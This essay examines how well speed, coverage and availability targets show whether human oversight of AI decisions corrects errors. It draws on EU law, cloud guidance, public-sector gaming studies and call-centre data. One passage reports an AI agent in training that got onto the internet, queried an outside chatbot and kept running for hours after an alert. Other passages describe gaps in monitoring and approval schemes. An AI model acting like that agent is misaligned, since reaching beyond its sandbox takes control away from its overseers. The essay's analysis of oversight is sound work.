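# Measuring whether human oversight of AI decisions corrects errors

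## Human oversight of AI decisions and the speed targets set for it

Human oversight of AI means that an organisation assigns people to watch an AI system's decisions and intervene when one is wrong or harmful. For example, a caseworker might read an AI's refusal of a benefit claim before the letter goes out, or an engineer might be on call to shut down a misbehaving program. A reviewer is a person who checks an AI decision and can let it stand or change it.

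Organisations that have people check AI decisions usually report service levels, which are promised standards of speed, availability or coverage, such as "95% of cases reviewed within one hour". These figures are easy to collect because a computer already logs when each case arrived and when somebody closed it. Checking whether the case was decided correctly takes far more work, so it matters how well service levels indicate whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes.

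### What oversight is for

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that the field has no shared understanding of human oversight. Their working definition is a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law require it. They define the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harms from the system.

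Oversight must be "deliberate", so catching an error by luck doesn't count. A claimant who spots a mistake in her own refusal letter isn't overseeing the decision, because nobody gave her that job. The test of effectiveness compares results with what would have happened without the oversight, and treats the number of errors and the harm they cause separately. A reviewer who fixes forty misspelt names but misses one family's wrongly stopped rent money has considerably reduced the number of errors while barely reducing the harm.

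Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways human oversight can be effective. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, a reviewer identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override the AI, which means changing what it decided or recommended. Synergy requires the reviewer to intervene on wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This standard also accounts for reviewers' own mistakes, which the other two can miss.

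### Reviewing, monitoring and stopping

Three rather different jobs go under the name of oversight, and a speed that suits one of them can be absurd for another.

Reviewing a single decision means examining one case and either accepting the AI's decision or changing it. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in one patient's AI-written report. The reviewer needs the facts of the case and enough time to consider them.

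Monitoring a system in aggregate means looking for patterns across many cases, often over days or weeks. If an AI starts to refuse one group of applicants twice as often as before, each refusal may look defensible by itself, and the problem will be visible only in the total. Somebody then retrains the model or restricts its use, rather than correcting a single output. (Gaube and colleagues use "monitoring" for any watching, including of single outputs. Here it means aggregate monitoring unless the context is an automatic alarm.) One person can do both jobs, like a radiologist who overrides a bad report and then tells the developers that the same fault keeps coming back.

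Stopping a system means halting it, or one of its jobs, altogether. Whoever gives the order doesn't need to know the right answer in any individual case, only that carrying on is too dangerous. The drawback is that any good work the system was doing stops too.

### What the usual service levels measure

Response time is the interval between two recorded moments, so it depends on which two are chosen. The clock might start when the AI issues its decision, when an alert reaches the reviewer, or when the reviewer opens the file. It might stop when somebody acknowledges the alert, or only once a corrected decision takes effect. Targets usually also specify a share of cases. A target of "95% within one hour" sets no limit on the other 5%, which could take an hour and a minute or a month. The interval also includes both waiting and review time, so a file returned after two days may have been investigated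 throughout, or may have sat untouched until a ninety-second review at the end.

Cloud providers now advise customers on building such time limits into AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as moving money or deleting data. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that high-risk actions pause for a reviewer, who should have enough context to decide within a set time. If nobody answers in time, the software should pass the request to a second reviewer or to management, or default to a safe outcome, typically blocking the action. The log should record who the reviewer was and when they were notified and responded.

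A company that follows this advice can promise that a risky action won't go ahead just because no one was available to review it. But a request that times out and is blocked is handled on schedule without any human judgment, so the company can't promise that anyone considered the action. Blocking can also cause harm. It protects the account holder when a bank transfer looks suspicious, but a claimant whose benefit payment is blocked goes without money.

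Availability is the share of time during which a qualified reviewer, or the mechanism for intervening, is ready to act. Even 99% availability over a 30-day month allows a little over seven hours with nobody there. Gaube and colleagues argue that for an intervention to succeed, the person needs authority, relevant skill, willingness to act and a correct understanding of the situation. A rota may therefore count a night-shift clerk as available even though the clerk lacks permission to reverse a decision.

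Coverage is the share of AI decisions that get a review, so its meaning depends on which decisions are counted. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agents' actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while an operator is made aware of them, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. A company could truthfully report 100% coverage of the approval tier even if no person reviews most of what its agents do. That may well be sensible, because AWS warns that sending every action to a human causes fatigue and rubber-stamp approvals, so higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean better oversight.

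It is not always clear what counts as a review. AWS describes "persistent trust grants", where a reviewer approves a pattern of action once and later actions that fit the pattern go through without another look. A person has reviewed those later actions only in the sense that they approved the pattern, perhaps months earlier, without seeing the actions themselves. An accurate coverage figure would count these actions separately from those a person reviewed individually.

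Software can also do the monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a requirement to monitor all reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models above a set level of capability. Automatic detectors and automated investigators handle the first stages, using what OpenAI estimates is roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. People get involved once there is an alert. "Everything is monitored" therefore means that software checks all of this activity and people see only the small part it passes on.

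Backlog is the number of cases waiting for review. AWS advises customers to monitor the depth of the approval queue so that they notice when reviews are piling up. A growing backlog is a worrying sign, but the size of a backlog means little by itself. In a steady queue, the average number of cases waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait (Little's law), so a desk that receives 300 cases a day and takes two days over each will have about 600 in hand even when it is keeping up. A shrinking backlog shows that cases are leaving faster than they arrive, which could mean more reviewers, fewer cases, or reviewers reading less of each case.

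### A stop within 35 seconds

The case for speed is strongest when stopping a dangerous system, because it can do more damage the longer it runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's page about that system, *Control Room*, measures the time from the "decision to intervene". Control Room is connected to every research job in which a model produces output, and that output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), attributes the 35 seconds to caching. The servers keep a temporary copy of a job's permission to run, so withdrawing that permission does not take effect immediately. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

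This is a good service level, with a defined start, end and scope. But it doesn't cover anything that has to happen before the decision.

OpenAI has also published targets for some of that earlier stretch. In its August 2026 statement, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity. If the monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Even if every target is met, a stop could come just over an hour after the activity surfaced, and the 35 seconds would make up about 1% of that time. The targets don't cover activity that the monitoring never surfaces.

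Two accurate response times for the same incident can differ widely, depending on whether the measurement ends when staff acknowledge the alert or when they stop the AI. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that on 20 September 2026 an agent in training got onto the internet and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

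A 35-second stop would have saved nearly all of those hours if staff had already decided to shut the run down and were struggling to do it, but it would not have helped much if they spent most of the time working out what was going on.

### What European law requires

The main legal duty of human oversight in the European Union is Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, says these systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

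Most of the article sets out what overseers must be able to do. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. They must also be free to disregard, override or reverse an output, and able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

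Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and no response time. Its closest rule to a numerical target covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, except in policing, migration, border control and asylum when the law considers the rule disproportionate. The rule sets a minimum number of checkers but no standard for how well they check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to test whether an organisation complies with wording like this.

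The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, as the National Law Review explains. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 applies to those systems from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI under the Act's Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the change.

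### Two desks

Suppose an agency uses an AI to decide benefit claims. The AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong, either granting money to people who aren't entitled to it or refusing people who are. A real agency would not know how many were wrong. The agency can send the decisions for review to Desk A, which reviews 98% of cases within two minutes, or to Desk B, which takes two days.

Desk A looks much better on a dashboard, and it may be the better desk. Two minutes is enough if the typical mistake is a birth date that doesn't match the register, and a claimant who was wrongly refused would get an answer almost at once. It is very little time if the reviewer has to call an employer to find out what someone earned in March. Desk B's reviewers may be making those calls, or its files may sit untouched until the second afternoon and then get the same two minutes. The two service levels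 don't show which of these possibilities is true.

People who measure public services have long distinguished between inputs, activity and outcomes. Inputs are what an organisation puts into oversight, such as salaries, training, software and a stop button. Activity is what the reviewers do, such as the files they open, the minutes they spend and the decisions they change. Outcomes are the results that differ because of the review, such as a correct award in place of a wrong refusal. The template that Gaube and colleagues offer for documenting oversight gives "reduced error rates" as its example of an outcome.

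Availability is mostly an input measure. Coverage and response time measure activity, and backlog measures work still to be done. The number of overrides also measures activity. It is easier to misclassify than the others because an override changes a decision and so looks like a result, but an override can also turn a correct award into a wrong refusal.

Delay can itself cause harm, as when a claimant with no money for food waits two days for a decision. For a runaway agent, the time taken to stop it comes close to being the outcome that matters. Response time can measure the harm of waiting, but not the harm of a wrong decision that arrives promptly. Pressure for speed may even add to the harm from wrong decisions. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward reviewers for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of engaging with them critically. To rank the two desks, the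 agency would have to know how many of the 500 wrong decisions review corrected and how many of the 9,500 right ones it made wrong.

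## How targets are gamed

The reviewers on Desk A know that the agency is timing them, which may change how they work. Gaming means meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose, or lowering performance where no target applies. This definition follows *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in England's public health service. In one of its examples, family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours. Many local health bodies responded by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead, as a voter complained to Tony Blair in 2005. Every appointment they booked then met the target, but a patient who wanted to see the doctor on a Thursday had to wait until Tuesday to book.

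### Prioritising, recording error and fraud

The second half of the definition needs a limit, because any target leads staff to put some work ahead of other work. If an agency asks its reviewers to clear refusals before awards, and awards wait longer as a result, the reviewers are prioritising honestly and not gaming the target. A workable test is whether the people who set the target would still be content if they knew how staff met it and what suffered as a result.

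The test is hard to apply when a desk has a target of finishing 95% of files within one hour and one file has already waited 61 minutes. Finishing that file can no longer help meet the target, so the supervisor puts everyone on files that can still be finished in time. Most claimants get a faster answer, which is what the agency wanted, but the late file might wait a month. This is prioritising if the supervisor would have chosen the same order without a target, but gaming if the late file waits only because it no longer counts.

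Correcting only some recording errors can make a figure wrong, even if each correction is accurate. Suppose a faulty clock makes 20 prompt reviews look late and 20 late reviews look prompt. The errors cancel out, so the reported share of on-time reviews is right. If staff then check only the files that look late, they will correct the records of the 20 prompt reviews but miss the 20 late ones, and the desk will report 20 more on-time reviews than it achieved. Whether this counts as gaming depends on why nobody checked the other files, and the staff may not be sure of the reason themselves.

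Fraud means knowingly recording something false. In the early 1990s, the British government judged health authorities by how much approved activity they bought for each pound. John Appleby of the King's Fund, a health think tank, recalls in *Take aim at NHS targets* that this led to "gaming and straight lying". Some authorities concentrated on the operations that would most improve the ratio, which was gaming rather than fraud because the operations were real. Mears and Webley (2010), in *Gaming of performance measurement in health care*, draw a parallel with tax compliance. The distinction between avoiding tax within the rules and evading it with a false return is a fair guide to the difference between gaming and fraud.

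A reviewer might click "reviewed" as soon as she opens a file, to stop the clock, and then read it. She has made a false record if the click certifies that she has reached a decision, but if nobody defined "reviewed", she has exploited a gap in the rules.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law while he was an economist at the Bank of England. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original statement that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

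The regularity Goodhart had in mind was the demand for money. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that his research at the Bank of England had found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this to argue for lifting direct controls on lending in 1971 and steering the money supply through interest rates instead. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, though it held up for a narrower measure. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to banks, which were newly free to compete and offered depositors far better rates. He noticed that in other countries too, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen to rely on, and he turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote".

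The banks weren't trying to fool anybody. They responded to new rules, and an old correlation stopped being useful.

The popular version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and covers much more. Davies objects to this broad reading in *goodhart as epistemologist*, pointing out that a thermostat measures and targets a room's temperature, and temperature remains a good measure. On this view, the law applies to proxies, which are measures of one thing that people use to track another. Response time is close to a direct measure when the aim is to stop a runaway agent, but it is a proxy when the aim is correct benefit decisions. Davies thinks that targeting the real goal avoids Goodhart's particular problem, but not that it ends gaming.

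The psychologist Donald Campbell independently reached a related conclusion. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) proposes two "pessimistic laws" about social statistics. The more people use a statistic to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

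His police example includes both. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime, which corrupted the statistic. They could also raise it, and corrupt justice itself, by helping a burglar get a lighter sentence if he confessed to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, many he hadn't committed.

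Campbell's example of an employment office is closer to a review desk. When managers judged staff by the number of cases they handled, staff held quick, ineffective interviews. Staff judged by the number of people they placed in jobs concentrated on the easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Switching from a measure of activity to one closer to outcomes therefore changed the problem but did not remove it. Campbell takes such evidence seriously but admits that it is mostly anecdotal.

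Goodhart's law is about losing information, while Campbell's also covers damage to the work being measured. A story told by the University of Bonn (2023) shows both. The French government of colonial Hanoi paid a reward for each rat's tail, as proof of a dead rat. Soon live rats were running around without tails, and some people had set up rat farms. The count of tails no longer indicated how many rats had died (Goodhart), and the scheme encouraged people to breed rats (Campbell).

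### Paying for speed when care is hard to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom, models how strongly a target should pull people away from other work, which Campbell's examples don't explain. In the model, a worker divides her attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them.

Here is a simple version. A reviewer spends s hours a day on speed, meaning clearing as many files as she can, and c hours on care, such as phoning employers to confirm someone's earnings. The agency can measure speed but not care, and on top of her salary it pays a bonus of p dollars for each hour's worth of speed. She is happy to work six hours a day, and beyond that each extra hour is more tiring than the last. If we put a dollar value on the tiredness, her gain from the day, apart from her salary, is:

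p × s − (s + c − 6)² / 2

The second term depends only on her total hours, so an hour of care is as tiring as an hour of speed. Without a bonus she works six hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so if the agency asks for two hours of speed and four of care, she'll do that.

Now the agency introduces a bonus of $1. Moving an hour from care to speed earns her a dollar and makes her no more tired, so she moves all four. She also works longer, stopping at seven hours, when the burden of a little more work equals the extra pay. She spends all seven on speed. In this version, even a one-cent bonus would make her stop spending any time on care.

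If she instead values care for its own sake, because she doesn't want people to lose their rent money, her gain includes an extra 4c − c²/2. The first bit of care is worth $4 an hour to her, and the value of each further bit falls steadily to zero at four hours. She stops adding care when more would be worth less to her than the bonus she would give up, so c = 4 − p. She spends the rest of her day on speed, which gives s = 2 + 2p, for bonuses up to $4.

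| Bonus per hour of speed | Indifferent to care: speed / care | Values care: speed / care |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2 h / 4 h | 2 h / 4 h |
| $1 | 7 h / 0 h | 4 h / 3 h |
| $2 | 8 h / 0 h | 6 h / 2 h |
| $4 | 10 h / 0 h | 10 h / 0 h |

Valuing care makes the loss of care gradual, but a large enough bonus still eliminates it. Each extra dollar of bonus adds two hours of speed and removes one hour of care. Introducing a small bonus is therefore worthwhile only if the agency values an hour of speed more than half as much as an hour of care. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for the best bonus similarly subtracts the value of what is lost from the value of what is gained, so the best bonus can even be negative.

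They also prove that if work done without care is worthless, the best contract of this salary-plus-bonus kind is a fixed wage with no bonus. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and easy to measure. The homeowner also wants attention to detail, which is much harder to write into a contract. The proof assumes that the worker will do some work without a bonus, since otherwise a fixed wage would produce neither speed nor care.

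Rewarding speed can instead increase care if the same effort improves both. For example, a reviewer who learns the benefit rules thoroughly may become both faster and more accurate. Reviewers can also be too careful, for instance by phoning three employers about a misspelt name. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar problem among contractors who own their equipment and so profit from looking after it. They find that tying pay strongly to output can usefully stop these contractors from being too cautious.

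### Running a whole service on targets

The reviewer in the model can earn one bonus. Bevan and Hood consider a government that runs an entire public service through targets, publishes ratings, and threatens to dismiss managers who miss the targets. They argue that this approach relies on two assumptions.

One is that the measured part of the work can stand for the whole, which they call synecdoche. They borrow a distinction between "dials", which give a reliable reading, and "tin openers", which only show that somebody should investigate. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, a shorter article from the same year, classes waiting times as dials and mortality as a tin opener, and says that there are no usable data on much of the clinical quality of health care. For a review desk, response time is a dial for speed. The override rate, the share of reviewed AI decisions that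 reviewers change, is a tin opener. If one reviewer changes 1% of decisions and her colleagues change 6%, either could be right, and a manager should find out why they differ.

The other assumption is that gaming will stay rare. Bevan and Hood describe three problems that were endemic in Soviet planning, and all of them could affect a review desk:

- Ratchet effects arise when managers base next year's target on this year's result. A desk that could review 98% of its files on time has a reason to stop at 96%, since an excellent year would earn it a harder target.
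- Threshold effects arise because a target rewards crossing a line. With a target of 95% within an hour, a desk that finishes 94% of files in ten minutes and the rest in 61 minutes fails. A desk that takes 59 minutes over every file passes, and the faster desk may learn to slow down.
- Output distortion means achieving the target at the expense of something important that nobody measures. The reviewer who gives up phoning employers is an example.

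Reducing one kind of gaming can worsen another. Setting each desk's target from its own past results reduces the threshold effect but strengthens the ratchet effect, and setting a single target for every desk does the reverse.

The amount of gaming depends on motive as well as opportunity, so Bevan and Hood distinguish four types of provider. "Saints" report their own failures, as a London hospital did in 2000 when it drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplants and suspended the programme. "Honest triers" don't volunteer bad news but don't manipulate the data either. Honest reporting doesn't guarantee good work, since this group includes the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which made no attempt to hide very high death rates in children's heart surgery in the 1990s. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the goals of whoever sets the targets but will game them given a reason and a chance,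 like the health bodies that restricted appointments. "Rational maniacs" don't share the goals and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. Bevan and Hood's example is Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered at least 215 patients.

These proportions can change. Bevan and Hood worry that honest staff will learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and become reactive gamers. In the bonus example, the value the reviewer put on care stayed the same. If it falls from $4 an hour to $2 because she sees her colleagues collect bonuses, a $1 bonus will leave her doing one hour of care a day instead of three.

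### Four ways to report 98% on time

Bevan and Hood argue that when an organisation reports that it has met its target, anyone who doesn't know how many of each type of person work there can't tell four situations apart. Suppose Desk A reports that it reviewed 98% of cases within its two-minute limit.

- All is well. The AI's mistakes are mostly mismatched birth dates, the reviewers check each one against the register, and no other work has suffered.
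- The desk reviews files quickly and well, but at the expense of something else. Perhaps the agency took two people off aggregate monitoring to staff it, and now nobody would notice a bias against one group of applicants.
- The reviews are on time but pointless, because reviewers accept whatever the AI decided without reading the file. All the recorded times are accurate.
- The desk missed its target and staff concealed it. They finished 70% of files within two minutes, and for most of the others they restarted the clock or typed in a false time.

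Gaming at real review desks can be harder to classify. A reviewer who skims each file will catch a wrong birth date but miss a wrong income. If the agency set the target only to get claimants a quick answer, skimming achieves that but makes the review less accurate, which the target doesn't cover. If the agency also wanted a genuine check, skimming defeats the target's purpose.

The agency would need different evidence to detect each problem. It could find the false times by checking them against an independent record of when files arrived and left, but that record would look normal if reviewers were approving files unread. Detecting unread approvals would require someone to examine the decisions again, and that wouldn't reveal the neglected monitoring. The on-time figure could also fall when oversight improves. If reviewers who had been approving everything unread began to read the files,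 it might drop from 98% to 80% while the desk corrected many more mistakes.

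## Fast but empty responses in call centres

A call-centre agent who answers the phone and hangs up responds quickly but helps no one, as does a reviewer who approves a file without reading it. Call centres have measured their speed for decades, so there is good evidence of how this happens.

Managers commonly use four measures:

- The share of calls answered within a set time, such as 80% within 20 seconds.
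- Average speed of answer, which is how long callers wait in the queue, on average, before an agent picks up.
- Average handle time, which is the average length of the calls that agents take.
- First-call resolution, which is the share of calls in which the agent solves the problem without the caller needing another contact.

A call centre can handle many calls, answer them quickly and keep them short without solving the callers' problems. Suppose 100 people ring a benefits office, and agents answer each call within 15 seconds and solve the problem in five minutes. Now suppose the agents first hang up on ten of these people after five seconds, and all ten ring straight back and get proper help. The office has now handled 110 calls, all answered within 15 seconds, and its average handle time has fallen from 5 minutes to about 4 minutes 33 seconds. It looks busier and more efficient, but it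 has solved the same 100 problems and made ten people ring twice. If the ten give up instead, the speed figures look just as good, but the office has solved only 90 problems.

### Agents who hung up

Agents at a small call centre run by an Israeli bank hung up on customers. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) analysed records of the more than 1.2 million calls the centre received in 1999. About 750,000 calls ended in the automated system, and in the other 450,000 the caller asked for an agent. Agents served about 80% of those callers, and the rest gave up waiting.

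From January to October, 7% of the calls that agents took lasted less than 10 seconds, compared with 2% in November and December. The centre's manager had discovered that most of these very short calls came from agents hanging up on customers to get extra rest, and in October the centre took steps to stop this. If 2% is the normal share, there were very roughly 12,000 to 16,000 excess short calls over those ten months.

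Brown and colleagues add that this behaviour is "not uncommon" and often results from distorted incentives, especially schemes that put too much weight on short calls or the number of calls an agent handles. This fits the multitask model, in which paying for speed draws effort away from care. But their remark is general, and the paper doesn't describe how this bank paid or judged its agents. The case is good evidence that agents hung up on many callers, and much weaker evidence that a target made them do it.

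Average handle time would have been a poor way to find the problem. If an extra 5% of calls last almost no time, the average falls by only about 5%, which a manager could easily mistake for efficiency. A histogram of call lengths would make the excess of very short calls obvious, but Brown and colleagues note that call centres typically kept only simple averages, often for half-hour blocks.

Listening to calls is another way to find empty responses. For *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the watchdog for the US Internal Revenue Service, listened to 200 recorded calls from early 2025. They judged the service acceptable in 148. In 13 calls, the line dropped or the employee disconnected before solving the problem, and in another nine the employee promised a transfer that never happened.

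The IRS told the auditors that possible causes of dropped calls include system faults, human error and employees ending calls on purpose. It can't easily tell which is most common, because its rules only require staff to record disconnections caused by connection faults. The IRS agreed with TIGTA's recommendation that staff record every kind of disconnection, and plans to send them an alert about the procedures.

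### Choosing which calls count

A call centre can also improve its figures by leaving calls out of the denominator. The IRS has long reported a "level of service" for about 30 phone lines that it calls Accounts Management. In the 2026 filing season, when most Americans send in their tax returns, the level of service was 73%. Yet people answered only 21% of the calls to those lines, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an independent organisation within the IRS that helps taxpayers.

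| 2026 filing season | Level of service | Share of all calls answered by a person | Average time on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts Management lines | 73% | 21% | 8 minutes |
| All IRS lines | 56% | 21% | 14 minutes |

Level of service is roughly the number of calls answered, divided by that number plus the calls that people abandon in the queue. It leaves out people who hang up before they reach the queue, as well as calls that the IRS routes to an automated response. (The full formula also counts some recorded information messages as successes, and busy signals and network faults as failures.)

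Suppose 1,000 people call the IRS. Of these, 710 never reach the queue, 210 speak to an employee and 80 give up in the queue. The level of service is 72%, because 210 of the 290 people who reached the queue spoke to an employee, but only 21% of all callers did. Now suppose a longer recorded menu makes 40 of the 80 give up before they reach the queue. The level of service rises to 84%, although employees still speak to only 210 people.

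The 21% figure is flawed too, because it counts callers who only wanted a recorded update as unanswered. The IRS says that level of service measures whether callers who ask for an employee can reach one, which is reasonable to measure. However, the IRS's voicebots (automated systems that talk to callers) completed only 17% of the calls they took. Adding those calls to the ones employees answered brings the total to about 30% of all calls.

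It also matters which lines are counted. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026), two of the three busiest lines aren't in the Accounts Management group. One is for people who can't pay their tax bill in full, and staff answered 31% of those calls after an average hold of 45 minutes. The other is for people whose returns an IRS filter has stopped on suspicion of identity theft, and who usually have to prove who they are to get their refund. Staff answered 19% of those calls.

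The reported level of service also depends on which months are counted. TIGTA's *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025) found that the IRS reported a level of service of 88% for the 2024 filing season, when it moves extra staff to the phones. On the same lines, it was 65% over the whole fiscal year and 48% in June.

TIGTA recommended that the IRS widely report figures for the whole year and for all phone lines staffed by people. The IRS refused, arguing that level of service doesn't show what taxpayers experience and that waiting times for other lines would confuse the public. The first reason supports replacing the measure more than it supports reporting less. The IRS also said it can't change the measure alone because the Treasury and the White House budget office set it. TIGTA replied that nothing prevents the IRS from publishing more.

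In January 2026, the IRS replaced level of service with an "assistor service rate", which adds live chats to the calculation. For the 2026 filing season, the old formula gives 72.5% and the new one 72.6%. The Taxpayer Advocate Service still calls the change a step in the right direction, because the IRS now treats the figure as a guide to funding live help instead of a measure of customer experience. In a statement reported by Newsday, the IRS said that self-service and other technology had allowed its staff to help people with more complex cases.

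A high target also took staff away from other work. The same employees answer calls and process letters, and in the 2025 season they spent more than a million hours waiting for calls. The IRS lowered its target from 85% to 70% for 2026, and idle time fell to about 333,000 hours. The Taxpayer Advocate Service believes this helped many people whose letters might otherwise have gone unanswered. Any benefit is hard to see in the totals, since the number of items needing manual processing across the IRS still rose from 9 million to 10.5 million.

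### Callbacks that count as no wait

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, reports its average speed of answer. Callers who face a wait of more than five minutes can hang up and ask for a callback. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) explains that anyone who accepts the first callback offer counts as having waited zero minutes.

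Suppose ten people ring a call centre, three hold for 50 minutes, and seven accept callbacks that come two hours later. If the callbacks are counted as zero wait, the average speed of answer is 15 minutes, even though nobody waited less than 50 minutes.

The real figures for the year to September 2025 were similar. SSA employees spoke to 9.3 million callers who had stayed on hold and 23.8 million by callback. The average speed of answer, which counts callbacks as zero, was 15 minutes, while callbacks took 108.6 minutes on average. Together, these figures imply an average wait of about 93 minutes between asking for an employee and speaking to one. Counting callbacks as zero is defensible as a measure of time stuck on the phone, since people can do other things while they wait, but it is a bad guide to how soon a caller will get help.

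About 25 million more calls ended without the caller getting any service, and SSA's average waiting times exclude them. Some of these callers gave up or found every line busy. Others had asked for callbacks that staff hadn't made by the end of the day. SSA cancels those callbacks instead of carrying them over, so the averages leave out some very long waits.

The Social Security Administration's reply, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), emphasises that the inspector general found the published figures accurate and the service better. Both points are true, but callers were waiting much longer than the headline figure suggested. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the average wait fell from 51 minutes to 19 for people who stayed on hold, and from 109 minutes to 62 for those waiting for a callback.

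SSA published callback waits earlier in 2025 but removed them that summer. SSA commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency changed its waiting-time figures to avoid discouraging people from calling, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) reports that the latest average speed of answer is 5.6 minutes for fiscal year 2026, down from 28 minutes in 2024.

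Part of the improvement may have come from delaying other work. In July 2025, SSA began assigning about 1,000 employees a day from its local offices to the phones, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. The SSA Office of the Inspector General didn't audit the effect on the local offices. SSA says it has found no major problems there and reports that office waits fell by more than 30% between 2024 and 2026. This is some evidence that the delay didn't simply move from the phones to the offices.

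### Is first-call resolution the cure?

The obvious remedy is to measure whether callers' problems get solved. TIGTA defines first-call resolution as the percentage of calls in which the agent resolves the problem without transferring, escalating, pausing or returning the call. The IRS has been developing a similar measure, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) includes "first-contact resolution where possible" in its definition of success.

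A hang-up should fail this test, but whether it does depends on who decides that a call was resolved. Agents who mark their own calls have an incentive to mark them resolved. A computer could instead count any call without a transfer or a callback as resolved, but it would then include hang-ups and the nine IRS calls in which the promised transfer never happened.

In fiscal year 2025, 87% of callers who answered the question in SSA's survey said that the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. Only people who had spoken to an employee could take the survey, so the figure excludes everyone who gave up in the queue and the roughly 35 million callers whom the automated system handled. Callers may also not know whether they got the right answer. In TIGTA's sample of 200 IRS calls, employees gave inaccurate information in 14. A caller who gets wrong advice from a polite employee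 may well report that the problem is solved and discover the error only later, for example from a penalty notice.

Another method is to count a problem as resolved if the caller doesn't ring again within a set time. TIGTA's definition doesn't specify a time, and the choice can change the result. Suppose 100 people ring and agents solve 70 of their problems. Of the other 30 people, ten ring again within a week, ten after a month, and ten give up. The centre will report 90% resolution with a seven-day window and 80% with a two-month window. No window will give the true figure of 70%, because the people who gave up look the same in the data as the people who got help.

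Staff also have to recognise when a repeat call is about the same problem. A man who rings about a late refund, then rings again about the identity check delaying it, has one problem, but staff may record two. If they record five of the ten early repeat calls as new problems, the seven-day figure rises from 90% to 95%. The centre could avoid this by counting any further call from the same person as a failure, but then it would penalise agents when a caller has a new question. A longer window makes such unfair penalties more common and delays the result.

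Making first-call resolution a target could make the service worse. TIGTA found that about 33% of IRS calls in fiscal year 2024 were transferred unresolved from one employee to another, and some of those transfers were necessary, for example when a caller needed an interpreter. An agent under pressure to resolve every call might guess at an answer instead of finding a colleague who knows it. First-call resolution is still a much better measure than handle time if someone other than the agent judges the result, but it can't show that the answer was right.

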